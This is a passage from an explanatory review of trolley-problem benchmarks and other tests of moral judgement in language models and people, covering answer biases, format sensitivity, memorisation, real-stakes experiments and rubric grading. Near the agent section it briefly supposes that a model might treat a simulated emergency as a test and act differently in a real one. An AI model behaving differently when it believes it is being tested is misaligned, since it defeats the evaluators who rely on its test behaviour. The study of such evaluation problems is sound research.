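These biases are a serious problem for trolley benchmarks. Refusing a sacrifice usually means both saying "no" and doing nothing, so a model with either bias would appear to object strongly to killing.

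### Separating a moral preference from a word preference

Researchers can detect these biases by reversing the question. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a story about a badly injured deer that your friend could put down. In one version, your friend is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will have the deer put down. In the other, your friend will go ahead unless you intervene, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "no" spares the deer in the first version but lets it die in the second, so someone with a settled view about the deer should give opposite answers.

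Lee and his colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias. But "no" means doing nothing in both of their questions, so a model biased only towards the word "no" would give the same answers. Adding two questions in which "yes" means doing nothing separates the two biases.

| Question | Wants the deer put down | Wants the deer spared | Prefers to do nothing | Prefers to say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
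| Your friend is waiting. Will you ask for the deer to be put down? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Your friend is waiting. Will you refrain from asking? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Your friend is about to do it. Will you intervene? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Your friend is about to do it. Will you let it happen? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

As with the inaction score in the CNI model, a consistent preference for doing nothing isn't necessarily a bias. Someone might think it wrong to order the killing but see no duty to stop a friend from doing it.

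Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions like the two about the deer. The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini also answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs, so it wasn't the most consistent model. The researchers had selected scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when it adopted different moral theories. The share of pairs with two "no" answers averaged about 17% in the full pool of 657 scenarios, compared with 30% in the selected set.

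Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes more thoroughly, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an act, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of 0.91 towards "no". The word itself accounted for 0.70 and the order of the answers for 0.21.

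GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no bias on the ordinary reversed questions, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. For example, it tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. In a yes/no question, affirming always means saying "yes", so a pull away from that word could have hidden this tendency.

The format mattered little when a model had a strong preference and most when it was nearly undecided. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the replies. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5% contained a clear choice, and these choices generally agreed with the same models' ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). So these models seem to have fairly stable preferences on the dilemmas, though a single yes/no question can obscure them.

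Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" also changed models' answers. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto's Moral Machine scores may therefore depend partly on the labels they chose. Himmelreich put an identical trolley question to the same version of GPT-4o twice, nine days apart, and its approval rate fell from 30% to 14%. He suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or some other part of the system that delivers the model's answers.

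### Victims, pictures and follow-up questions

If a victim's race or gender is morally irrelevant, changing it should not change the verdict. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials, using four dilemmas about people with different protected characteristics. All nine had significant biases, but which groups they favoured depended on the model and the dilemma. A developer who corrected a model's bias in one dilemma therefore could not assume that it would be fair in the others.

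In a smaller study, *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one small model 31 trolley prompts, about half of which varied the people's identities. The model stated lower confidence in several of the prompts that varied identities, but the researchers kept only one response to each prompt, so the differences could be due to chance.

In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues instead varied the identity of the person deciding. A small Qwen model diverted the trolley in about 80% of switch cases when it played an American, but in only 20% when it played a French person. Among real French respondents, the figure was about 90%. The instructions told the model to adopt "all the typical stereotypes" of its character, and the prompts were in several languages. The result is therefore better evidence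 of how the model plays a French person than of its own view of the trolley problem.

Showing a dilemma as an image can make a model much less sensitive to how many people would live or die. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, presented the same dilemmas as text and as video-game-style scenes with the text inside the image. With text alone, the probability that Llama 3.2 90B would act rose from about 0.1 when acting saved one person and killed ten to 0.6 when it saved ten and killed one. With the image, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers were. The models could copy out the text in the images almost perfectly, so they probably hadn't misread it. When the models first described the image in words and decided from that description, they mostly behaved as they did with text.

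Yang and colleagues compare this to people's fast, intuitive thinking. The experiment doesn't establish that similarity, because a model might be able to copy text from an image but still use it less in a decision. Either way, Llama's answers to the images didn't reliably predict how it would weigh lives in a written dilemma.

*TrolleyBench* tests whether a model contradicts itself in response to follow-up questions. For example, after a model approves of turning the trolley, a tester could ask it whether killing an innocent person is ever acceptable. The benchmark has one score for contradictions and another, based on entropy, for how much the answers vary. For yes/no answers, entropy is normally 0 if they are all the same and 1 if they are evenly split. DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 mini were only moderately consistent. But a follow-up question can draw attention to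 something the respondent had overlooked, and then changing the answer is better than repeating it.

### Reciting a familiar case

A model might also give a steady answer because it has memorised one. People often discuss the switch and footbridge cases online, so a model could learn the usual verdicts without being able to judge a new case. Less famous dilemmas have the same problem to some extent. Nineteen of Huang's 20 dilemmas use their original published wording, and Huang acknowledges that the models had plausibly seen them in training.

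Himmelreich's study offers a limited check because some of his prompts only named the problem, while others described it. When the prompt only named the switch case, GPT-4o rarely approved when asked "Should I pull the lever?", but approved 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. So the name alone could be enough to produce the usual verdict, as we would expect if the model had memorised it. Memorisation explains the footbridge results less well. When asked whether to push the man, OpenAI's o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time if the prompt only named the case. If the prompt described the case, it never refused, and it approved of pushing him 71% of the time. Most people reject the push, so the model wasn't repeating the majority verdict, though it may have been repeating a utilitarian argument from its training data.

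A more direct test would change one fact so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Suppose the five people on the main track are already dead, so turning the trolley would kill someone and save nobody. A model that still recommends turning it "to save five lives" has recognised the story but missed the changed fact. The tester could then make the same change to Rehren's gas story, which has a similar structure but no trolley. If the model got the gas story right and the trolley story wrong, familiarity with the trolley problem would be the likely cause.

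Everyone can agree on the right answer to the altered case, even if they disagree about the original. But testers would need to keep inventing new alterations, because a model could memorise a published one as easily as the original.

### When steady answers are not enough

Developers can also train a model to be more consistent without making its judgements better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned moral theory, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged best. The researchers then tested it on other moral questions.

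| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and less affected by the order of the options, but slightly more willing to accept a user's assumptions and slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables. It still often agreed with each side of a dispute when that side told the story. Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples reduced order-related changes more than training did, to 2.1%, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

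The study used one small model and trained each version only once, so the exact figures may not generalise. Its main point doesn't depend on those figures, because a model that answered "turn the trolley" to every question would be perfectly consistent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues recommend measuring consistency and validity separately.

How much consistency we need depends on the purpose. A psychologist comparing two large groups can tolerate some random variation in individual answers, because it tends to average out. Someone asking a chatbot for advice usually gets only one answer, so they have reason to worry if a different wording could reverse it.

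A good judge should also change their answer when something relevant changes. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama's answers were steadier with images than with text, but only because they no longer varied with the number of lives at stake. A test of moral judgement therefore needs to include relevant changes as well as irrelevant ones.

It isn't always obvious whether a change is irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini never approved of pushing the man when Himmelreich described the footbridge case and asked "Should I push?", but it approved in 92% of its answers when he asked whether pushing was morally permissible. He treats the two questions as different ways of eliciting the same view. But a person could, without contradiction, think that pushing the man is permissible and still advise a friend against it.

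## Whether answers to imagined dilemmas predict conduct

A person can answer a dilemma the same way every time and still act differently when somebody is really in danger. A philosopher testing a principle can largely ignore this, but it matters a great deal to anyone who grades moral judgement by trolley answers, because we value good judgement largely for the conduct it leads to. The issue is external validity, or whether test results hold in other settings.

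### Laughter on the footbridge

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted 65 studies from 2000 to 2012 that used trolley problems. They feared that psychologists were learning how people respond to a few strange stories and mistaking this for a general theory of moral judgement. In their view, people don't take the stories seriously, the stories don't resemble the moral choices people face in life, and the stories may not engage the same mental processes as those choices. They ran a small study on each point.

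In the first, 84 undergraduates read either the switch case or the footbridge case. Of those who read the footbridge case, 63% found it at least a little humorous, compared with 33% for the switch case. Bauman and colleagues argue that people amused by a death are partly disengaged from the moral issue and may feel less compassion for the victim. But amusement is unlikely to explain why people judge the two cases differently. If it made people more lenient, the students should have judged the footbridge case less harshly, yet they thought pushing the man was much more wrong than flipping the switch (3.3 against 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 5).

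In an online study, 223 people rated how realistic five scenarios were, from 1 to 7. The footbridge case averaged 3.5 and the switch case 3.9. An older dilemma about a husband who could steal a drug for his dying wife averaged 4.8, while short scenarios about gay marriage and abortion averaged 6.4 and 6.5. The high ratings for the last two are unsurprising, since they describe things that happen every day. Most participants would also have had opinions about them already, which is a drawback for studying how people judge something new. However, trolley problems are no longer new either. When Bauman and colleagues asked 70 psychology students, 64% recognised the switch case.

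The last study examined the discomfort that people with strong moral convictions tend to feel around those who don't share them. Bauman and colleagues asked 48 people how they would feel about having a roommate, doctor, close friend and so on who disagreed with them about a trolley case. Stronger convictions went with more discomfort only among participants who found the stories relatively realistic. This is the most worrying of the three results, because it suggests that an unrealistic story can fail to produce part of a normal moral reaction. It is also rather fragile. The sample was small, the result for the switch case was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the realism scale included two questions about whether the story was funny.

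The psychologist Douglas Mook gave the standard defence of artificial experiments in 1983, arguing that a laboratory need not resemble the world. An experimenter can test a theory's predictions under conditions that never occur elsewhere, then apply the theory, rather than the result, outside the laboratory. Christensen and colleagues defended dilemmas in a similar way. Bauman and colleagues accept the argument, but point out that even Mook required an experiment to engage the process under study. For example, geneticists can learn about people from fruit flies because DNA works in much the same way in both, but fruit flies would be no use for studying human bones.

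An artificial story can therefore show that personal force affects moral judgement if people judge the story by the same process they use in real life. Researchers can check that assumption only by comparing people's answers with their behaviour, not by collecting answers to more stories.

### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, made this comparison with students at Ghent University in Belgium. The students first rated the sacrifice in each of ten trolley-style dilemmas, from "absolutely inappropriate" to "absolutely appropriate". They also completed questionnaires about empathy, psychopathic traits and enjoyment of hard thinking.

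One to two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory alone and found two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, and that the student could press a button to send the current to the single mouse instead. The experimenter then started the timer. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learnt this only afterwards. One student withdrew after seeing the set-up, and 192 completed the experiment.

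Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

| | Imagined mice | Real mice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83 | 192 |
| Did not redirect the shock | 34% | 16% |
| Link with trolley answers (odds ratio) | 2.14 | 1.35 |
| p-value for the link | 0.030 | 0.406 |

Students were about half as likely to do nothing to protect the five mice when the mice were real as when they were imaginary. Their approval of sacrifices in the ten dilemmas predicted whether they said they would press the button for imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict whether they pressed it for real ones. The odds ratio measures the strength of this link, with 1 meaning no link.

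The answers did predict how students experienced the real decision. Those who had been more approving of sacrifices had fewer doubts about their choice, felt less uncomfortable and, if they pressed the button, did so faster. Students with more psychopathic traits were more approving of sacrifices in the ten dilemmas, as Bartels and Pizarro had found, but they were no more likely to press the button. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that students who redirected the real shock did so out of concern for the greater good. That goes further than the evidence, because the lack of a link with psychopathic traits doesn't show what their motive was.

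Many students suspected a trick. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shocks would come, they gave an average of 55%. By then they had seen the timer run out without any shocks, which may have made them remember being more suspicious than they were. Most reported a lot of discomfort, with an average rating of 5.34 out of 7, and excluding the most sceptical students didn't change the results.

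The timing is a more serious problem. One group of students imagined the mice straight after rating the dilemmas, while the others met the real mice a week or two later. Rehren found that people reverse about one in seven of their answers to such dilemmas within about a week. We would therefore expect the link to weaken somewhat even if both groups had only imagined the mice.

### A difference that may not be there

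*Psychological Science* published four commentaries on the experiment. In one, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a link can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing significantly. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant.

The odds ratio of 1.35 for the real mice has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes 1, which would mean that trolley answers do not predict real choices, and 2.14, the odds ratio for imagined choices, which would mean that they predict both equally well. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) agreed that the experiment was too small to settle whether trolley answers predict real and imagined choices equally well, but they still thought it more likely than not that the answers predict imagined choices better.

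Plunkett and Greene (2019) questioned the calculation for the real mice. The students had rated both the sacrifice and the refusal in each dilemma. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to measure which option each student preferred, and this preference came closer to predicting the real choice (odds ratio 1.56, p = 0.077).

They also recalculated the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses fit the data. Bostyn and colleagues had found that the data fitted "no link" 5.6 times as well as the alternative. With the new measure, the figure was 0.95, which favours neither. Bostyn and Roets objected that subtracting the ratings loses information, since a student who approves of both options gets the same score as one who approves of neither. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but the finding of no link is not firm, because it depends so much on how researchers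 combine the two ratings.

The increase from 66% to 84% in the share of students who acted doesn't depend on any of this. Bostyn and colleagues thought it counted against the dual-process theory, because a real dilemma should provoke more emotion and so lead to more refusals. But a defender of the theory could reply that pressing a button is an impersonal act, which should provoke little resistance, and that seeing five mice about to suffer is upsetting too.

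### An illusion is not an eye test

More broadly, Plunkett and Greene argue that Bostyn and colleagues misunderstood what the dilemmas are for. Psychologists use the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases to separate mental processes within the same person, which doesn't require the answers to predict how each person will act.

Plunkett and Greene compare the dilemmas to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion helps psychologists study how vision works, even though it doesn't predict how sharp somebody's eyesight is. Even if everyone gave the same pair of answers to the switch and footbridge cases, so that the answers couldn't distinguish one person from another, psychologists would still have to explain why the two cases get different answers.

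Some researchers see an indirect connection between answers to these dilemmas and conduct. Psychopaths and patients with certain kinds of brain damage behave badly in real life, and they also accept more sacrifices in cases like the footbridge, as the dual-process theory predicts. This links the dilemmas to behaviour in clinical groups, but it doesn't show that answers predict what an ordinary person will do.

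Bostyn and Roets replied that their method was much like Greene's. He compares a switch with a push to see what changes, and they compared an imagined choice with a real one. They also saw no reason to stop studying differences between people, which Plunkett and Greene themselves say the dilemmas can sometimes measure.

Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended the dilemmas on other grounds. Few of us will ever have to make such a choice, but we often judge people who have, and our answers may show how we judge them.

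These are good reasons to keep using dilemmas in psychology, but they don't justify ranking people or models by their trolley answers. For that, the answers would have to distinguish good moral judges from bad ones, which Plunkett and Greene say is not what the dilemmas do best.

### Meals, shocks and dollars

Other experiments with real consequences have had mixed results. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that they compared imagined and real trolley problems before the mouse experiment. In one of their studies, participants' choices affected the distribution of extra meals to children.

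Some of the results differed from those with mice, and Bostyn and Roets suggest that the kind of harm may explain why. Their students believed they were causing pain, whereas the children could only lose a meal that the experiment had provided. The children were also on another continent and would not be affected for weeks.

Bostyn's group has since replaced the mice with people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, by Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), 794 participants faced three people who wore electrodes and were working with the researchers. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to shock the third instead. This time the shocks were real. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that choosing the third person meant approaching them, making eye contact and pushing a button attached to their shoulder.

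Answers to ordinary dilemmas two weeks earlier did predict these choices. The researchers call the prediction moderate in their summary, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his own article for general readers. By either description, trolley answers are related to conduct, but too weakly to reliably forecast what a particular person will do.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn adds that a participant's first choice did not predict the second. This can be true even though two thirds of participants repeated their choice. If 79% of people picked the more popular option each time, and the two choices were unrelated, about a third would still switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33).

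Participants' reasons often had little to do with utilitarianism or duty. Some thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other. One refused responsibility, saying that "fate has decided who was sitting where". The usual trolley story excludes most of these reasons, because the people on the track have no history and the choice comes only once.

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) describes an online trolley game in which the trolley destroyed other participants' one-dollar bonuses if it hit them. The 301 players had answered imaginary life-and-death trolley problems four or five years earlier. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss then were 13 percentage points more likely to do so throughout the new game.

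This link is surprisingly durable, but some of the scenarios had nothing on one track, so choosing the smaller loss harmed nobody. When Dickinson counted only the scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was only marginally significant. As with the mice, the "dark" personality traits that had predicted imaginary choices mostly failed to predict real ones. People who did better on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to choose the smaller loss every time.

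Dickinson also cites a 2025 replication of the mouse experiment by Bostyn's group, and describes the results of such attempts as mixed. The experiments suggest that trolley answers are weakly linked to behaviour, and that the strength of the link depends on the set-up. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, warn against building sweeping theories on a single experiment, however vivid. Their example is Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which 65% of participants gave what they believed was a 450-volt shock. A person's response to caged mice may predict how they would treat a colleague no better than their response to a trolley problem does.

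### Self-driving cars

People often cite self-driving cars as the case where answers to the trolley problem would become conduct. If a crash is unavoidable and the car can still steer, its software will in effect determine who gets hurt. A programmer could build in the answer that people give to the dilemma, and the car's behaviour would then match what people say. The Moral Machine relied on this resemblance between the dilemma and a real crash.

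The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the trolley problem is only partly like deciding how self-driving cars should respond in accidents. One difference is that the bystander decides alone and in seconds, while engineers, companies, regulators and the public can spend years setting a policy for a whole class of situations.

Trolley stories also leave out legal and moral responsibility. We're supposed to ignore who caused the danger and who will be sued, but a carmaker has to consider both. For example, a pedestrian who ran into the road may have a weaker complaint than one who was standing on the pavement.

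Outcomes on the road are also uncertain. The bystander knows that either five people or one will die, whereas a car might have sensor readings that suggest a 70% chance that the shape ahead is a person, and a rough estimate of how likely each manoeuvre is to kill anyone. Nyholm and Smids therefore thought that the ethics of risk would be more useful to engineers than the trolley literature.

Johannes Himmelreich added in 2018 that the usual crash dilemma awkwardly assumes a car with too little control to stop but enough to steer towards one person rather than another. He thought that ordinary driving raised more important questions, such as how fast to approach a crossing when something blocks the view. Each decision carries a tiny risk, but every car running the software will repeat it, so a small change could affect many lives. He also argued that crash dilemmas lead people to give a moral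 answer to a partly political question, namely how people who disagree about ethics should settle on rules for roads they share.

In a chapter that Lillehammer summarises, Nyholm argues that the comparison is still useful because trolley cases draw attention to some issues that matter for self-driving cars, and listing the differences helps to clarify what else matters. The second benefit seems greater, since a car could give the approved verdict on every trolley case and still approach crossings dangerously fast.

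### When a language model acts

A chatbot's verdict on a dilemma is only text, but the same model can also work as an agent, with software connecting it to tools so that its output sends a message, moves money or changes a file. To find out whether its verdicts predict its conduct, a tester could ask it about a sacrifice and later give it a task with the same trade-off, where redirecting the harm requires using a tool.

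*TPvG* (Zhang, Yu and Liu, 2026) compares single answers with repeated decisions, though not in a trolley case. It adapts a 2012 experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people could give up money to reduce the electric shocks someone else received. According to Bostyn and colleagues, people in that experiment were more willing to harm others for profit when the shocks and money were real than when they were imaginary.

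Zhang and colleagues turned it into text and gave it to 11 models in five formats. In two formats, the model answered a single question about what it would do, and in the other three, it repeatedly decided how much to spend.

| Format | Average kept by the 11 models | Kept by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One question, short description | £0.36 | £0.00 |
| One question, fuller description | £0.55 | £0.00 |
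| Repeated decisions | £7.28 | £8.14 |
| Repeated decisions, fuller set-up | £7.31 | £10.00 |
| Repeated decisions, with descriptions of how the person's hand moved | £4.86 | £3.19 |

Nearly all of these models chose to give up all the money to spare a stranger pain when they answered only once, but most kept a good deal of it when they had to decide repeatedly. Two of the Qwen models kept nothing in any format.

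The wording may partly explain the change. The single question was "What would you choose to do?", while the repeated version was about how much the model would spend on this trial, which invites a partial amount. In one format, GPT-4o kept exactly £10.00 every time, which looks more like a fixed habit than weighing pain against money on each trial.

Describing the victim's reaction made the models more generous on average, but people in the original experiment kept more money as the situation became more realistic. So even when a model gives an answer similar to a person's, their choices may differ once consequences appear.

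All the models are from older generations, and newer ones may behave differently. The repeated decisions also had no real consequences, since the money and the pain existed only in the text. The experiment shows that a model's choices can change with the format, but Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the models for trolley verdicts or give them tools. We therefore can't infer from it whether a model that refuses to push the man would also refuse to cause a comparable harm as an agent.

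A direct test would have to keep the wording and the trade-off the same and change only whether the model's answer triggers an action. Even then, a model might treat a simulated emergency as a test and act differently in a real one. Bostyn and colleagues had a similar problem with their sceptical students.

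## Tests that look past the verdict

Besides asking for a verdict, a tester who wants to know how a model judges can ask it to pick out the facts that matter, explain why they matter, and say what else it would need to know. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that researchers had rarely asked for all three.

| What the papers did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
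| Compared answers with a reference standard | 52 | 75% |
| Used artificial dilemmas, such as trolley problems | 37 | 54% |
| Asked the model for its reasons | 33 | 48% |
| Graded the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Tested whether the model could tell which facts matter | 23 | 33% |
| Tested whether the model knew when it needed more information | 3 | 4% |

Nearly all the papers used stories whose authors had already removed most of the irrelevant details. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. But an AI agent working through an inbox might have to spot the one message in 200 that shows a colleague is in danger. Only one paper, by the survey's count, made a model find the relevant details in raw information.

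Snoswell and colleagues would test whether a model is reasonable rather than correct, since reasonable people disagree about many cases. They take the idea of reasonableness from the political philosopher John Rawls. A reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. People can cooperate with a reasonable person even when they disagree, because they can predict which reasons will persuade that person. Foot and Anscombe could both meet this standard when answering a question about the scarce drug.

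### Performance without competence

Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues made a related case in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). Suppose a hospital wants a model to help allocate organs, and the model has answered 100 test cases well. The hospital still needs to know whether it will answer the next case well. It should if its earlier answers depended on the right considerations, but it may not if it merely recognised the test cases. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), this is why the researchers call competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

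They see three obstacles to testing for it. One is imitation, because models have read the standard moral test questions along with the commentary on them, and are good at guessing what a questioner wants to hear. Haas and her colleagues therefore want adversarial questions, which are new to the model and designed to defeat such guessing. In their example, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child, which makes the son both the child's father and, genetically, its half-brother. A model that matches the story to more familiar ones might condemn it as incest, although no relatives have had sex.

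Another obstacle is that many considerations can matter. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The researchers want testers to vary many such details in each question, both relevant and irrelevant. A competent model should change its answer for the party but not for the day of the week. These variations can provide evidence of competence, whereas adversarial questions mainly expose incompetence. In the switch case, a tester could vary the number of people on each track and the colour of the trolley. The tester should also vary the wording and format, because changes to either can reverse a model's answer.

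The remaining obstacle is moral pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, and better questions cannot remove those differences. The researchers suggest that writing tests for particular cultures may require an international effort.

### Finding the facts that matter

Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities and tested each one. In their first experiment, six models and 22 lay people analysed 12 short stories from earlier research. One was the dilemma of Heinz, whose dying wife needs a drug he can't afford. Another 590 people then compared the analyses in pairs and chose the better one for each ability.

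The second experiment used 12 new stories. The researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. Professional philosophers also wrote analyses this time, and 586 people compared the analyses. The table shows how many of the six models differed significantly from the lay people.

| Ability | Tidy, published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant features | 4 better | 3 worse |
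| Weighting them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Explaining why they matter | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching an overall judgement | 1 better | No difference |
| Recognising missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

The differences were modest. GPT-4o scored highest at identifying features in the published stories, and its score implies that people would prefer its analysis to a lay person's about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest on the new stories, where the equivalent figure was about 41%.

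The researchers had picked the best lay answer to each story, so the models' answers were compared with better ones than a typical person gives. They did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain the reversal. Unlike the old stories, the new ones contained irrelevant details and could not have been in the models' training data. Either difference could have caused the drop, and 12 stories are too few to say much about moral problems in general.

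The results also depend on the people who compared the analyses. In the first experiment, Kilov and colleagues found that on average 72% of them agreed on which answer was better. With about 12 people per comparison, coin flips would produce an average majority of about 61%, so agreement was above chance but not strong. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any of the five abilities. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with such stories, or people without that training don't recognise when it has helped.

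Models did much better on a newer test. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar calls the earlier work, which he co-wrote, a "baby eval" and describes a follow-up with 1,000 computer-generated stories. Models listed the morally relevant features of each story, then did so again after the researchers had added distractions such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat. The two lists were largely the same, and Lazar concludes that the models "see right through the noise". The distractions did badly confuse one very small model.

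This is good evidence that such distractions no longer affect leading models. But the test compares a model's list with its own earlier list, so a model that left out the same fact both times would still look robust. Lazar suggests a harder version using real activity logs of AI agents in which something morally important is known to have happened.

### Marking the reasoning

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to grade reasoning on a larger scale. They recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write scoring rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, while in others an AI agent has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed every rubric.

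A model earns credit for meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones. The following rubric for the switch case is invented and much shorter than a real one.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer that turns the trolley | Answer that leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that turning it kills someone who would otherwise live | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the number of deaths | +2 | Yes | Yes |
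| Explains why one consideration outweighs the other | +3 | No | Yes |
| Asks whether anyone could warn the workers | +1 | Yes | No |
| Treats the one person's death as unimportant | −3 | No | No |
| **Score** | | **9 out of 12** | **11 out of 12** |

No criterion mentions the verdict, so either answer could have earned full marks. Chiu and colleagues checked whether their real rubrics were neutral by having experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These averages also help to interpret the models' results, because even careful expert arguments of about 500 words each fell far short of the maximum of 1.

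The researchers tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about logical process, which covers how a model weighs conflicting considerations. They satisfied 50% to 54% of the criteria in the other three categories. The scores barely correlated with results on popular tests of maths, coding and general reasoning.

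These figures are for the models' "thinking traces", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers of closed models usually release only a summary of these traces, so a low score may partly reflect a short summary. Longer traces are also more likely to satisfy a criterion, which may be why small models often beat larger ones from the same company. So the researchers also calculated a score that corrects for length.

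A model's score can depend heavily on whether its thinking traces or its final answers are graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking traces satisfied only 27% of the logical criteria, the lowest figure among the 14 models. When Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, applied the same rubrics to the final answers of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 75%.

### Are the models bad, or the rubrics?

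Zhu and Lazar think that such scores make models look worse than they are. Without human answers to the same questions, we don't know whether 70% is poor or excellent. They therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing a rubric, and checked how much of the human rubric's content each model's rubric covered. The table shows results for four of the seven models they tested on 100 dilemmas.

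| Model | Coverage by its rubric | Coverage by its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

The models can evidently identify many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer. But Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, did about as well at writing rubrics as the leading models. A rubric only has to list considerations, which may be an easier part of moral reasoning than using them in an answer.

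Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria were too narrow. The philosophers were told that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but some criteria combined several demands or required a point to be made in a particular way. GPT-5.4 looked for criteria that broke this rule and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. This process changed 44% of the 11,450 criteria. After these revisions, the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

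Some of the original criteria were probably too strict. But broader criteria are easier to meet, so scores would tend to rise whether or not the originals were faulty. The two models that rewrote the criteria were also among the 13 whose scores improved. The revisions would be more convincing if philosophers had decided which criteria to change without knowing the effect on the scores.

After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Zhu and Lazar have weakened the evidence that models are bad at moral reasoning, but a test that barely separates these two models can't show that the best models are good at it. They acknowledge that rubrics don't test whether an argument contains fallacies or whether its conclusion follows.

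### Do the judgements fit together?

A model could explain every judgement well and still contradict itself across cases. Suppose it rates wounding civilians as worse than destroying a temple, destroying a temple as worse than hitting an ally's tank, and hitting an ally's tank as worse than wounding civilians. No ranking of the three wrongs could produce these answers. Judgements that never form such a cycle are called transitive.

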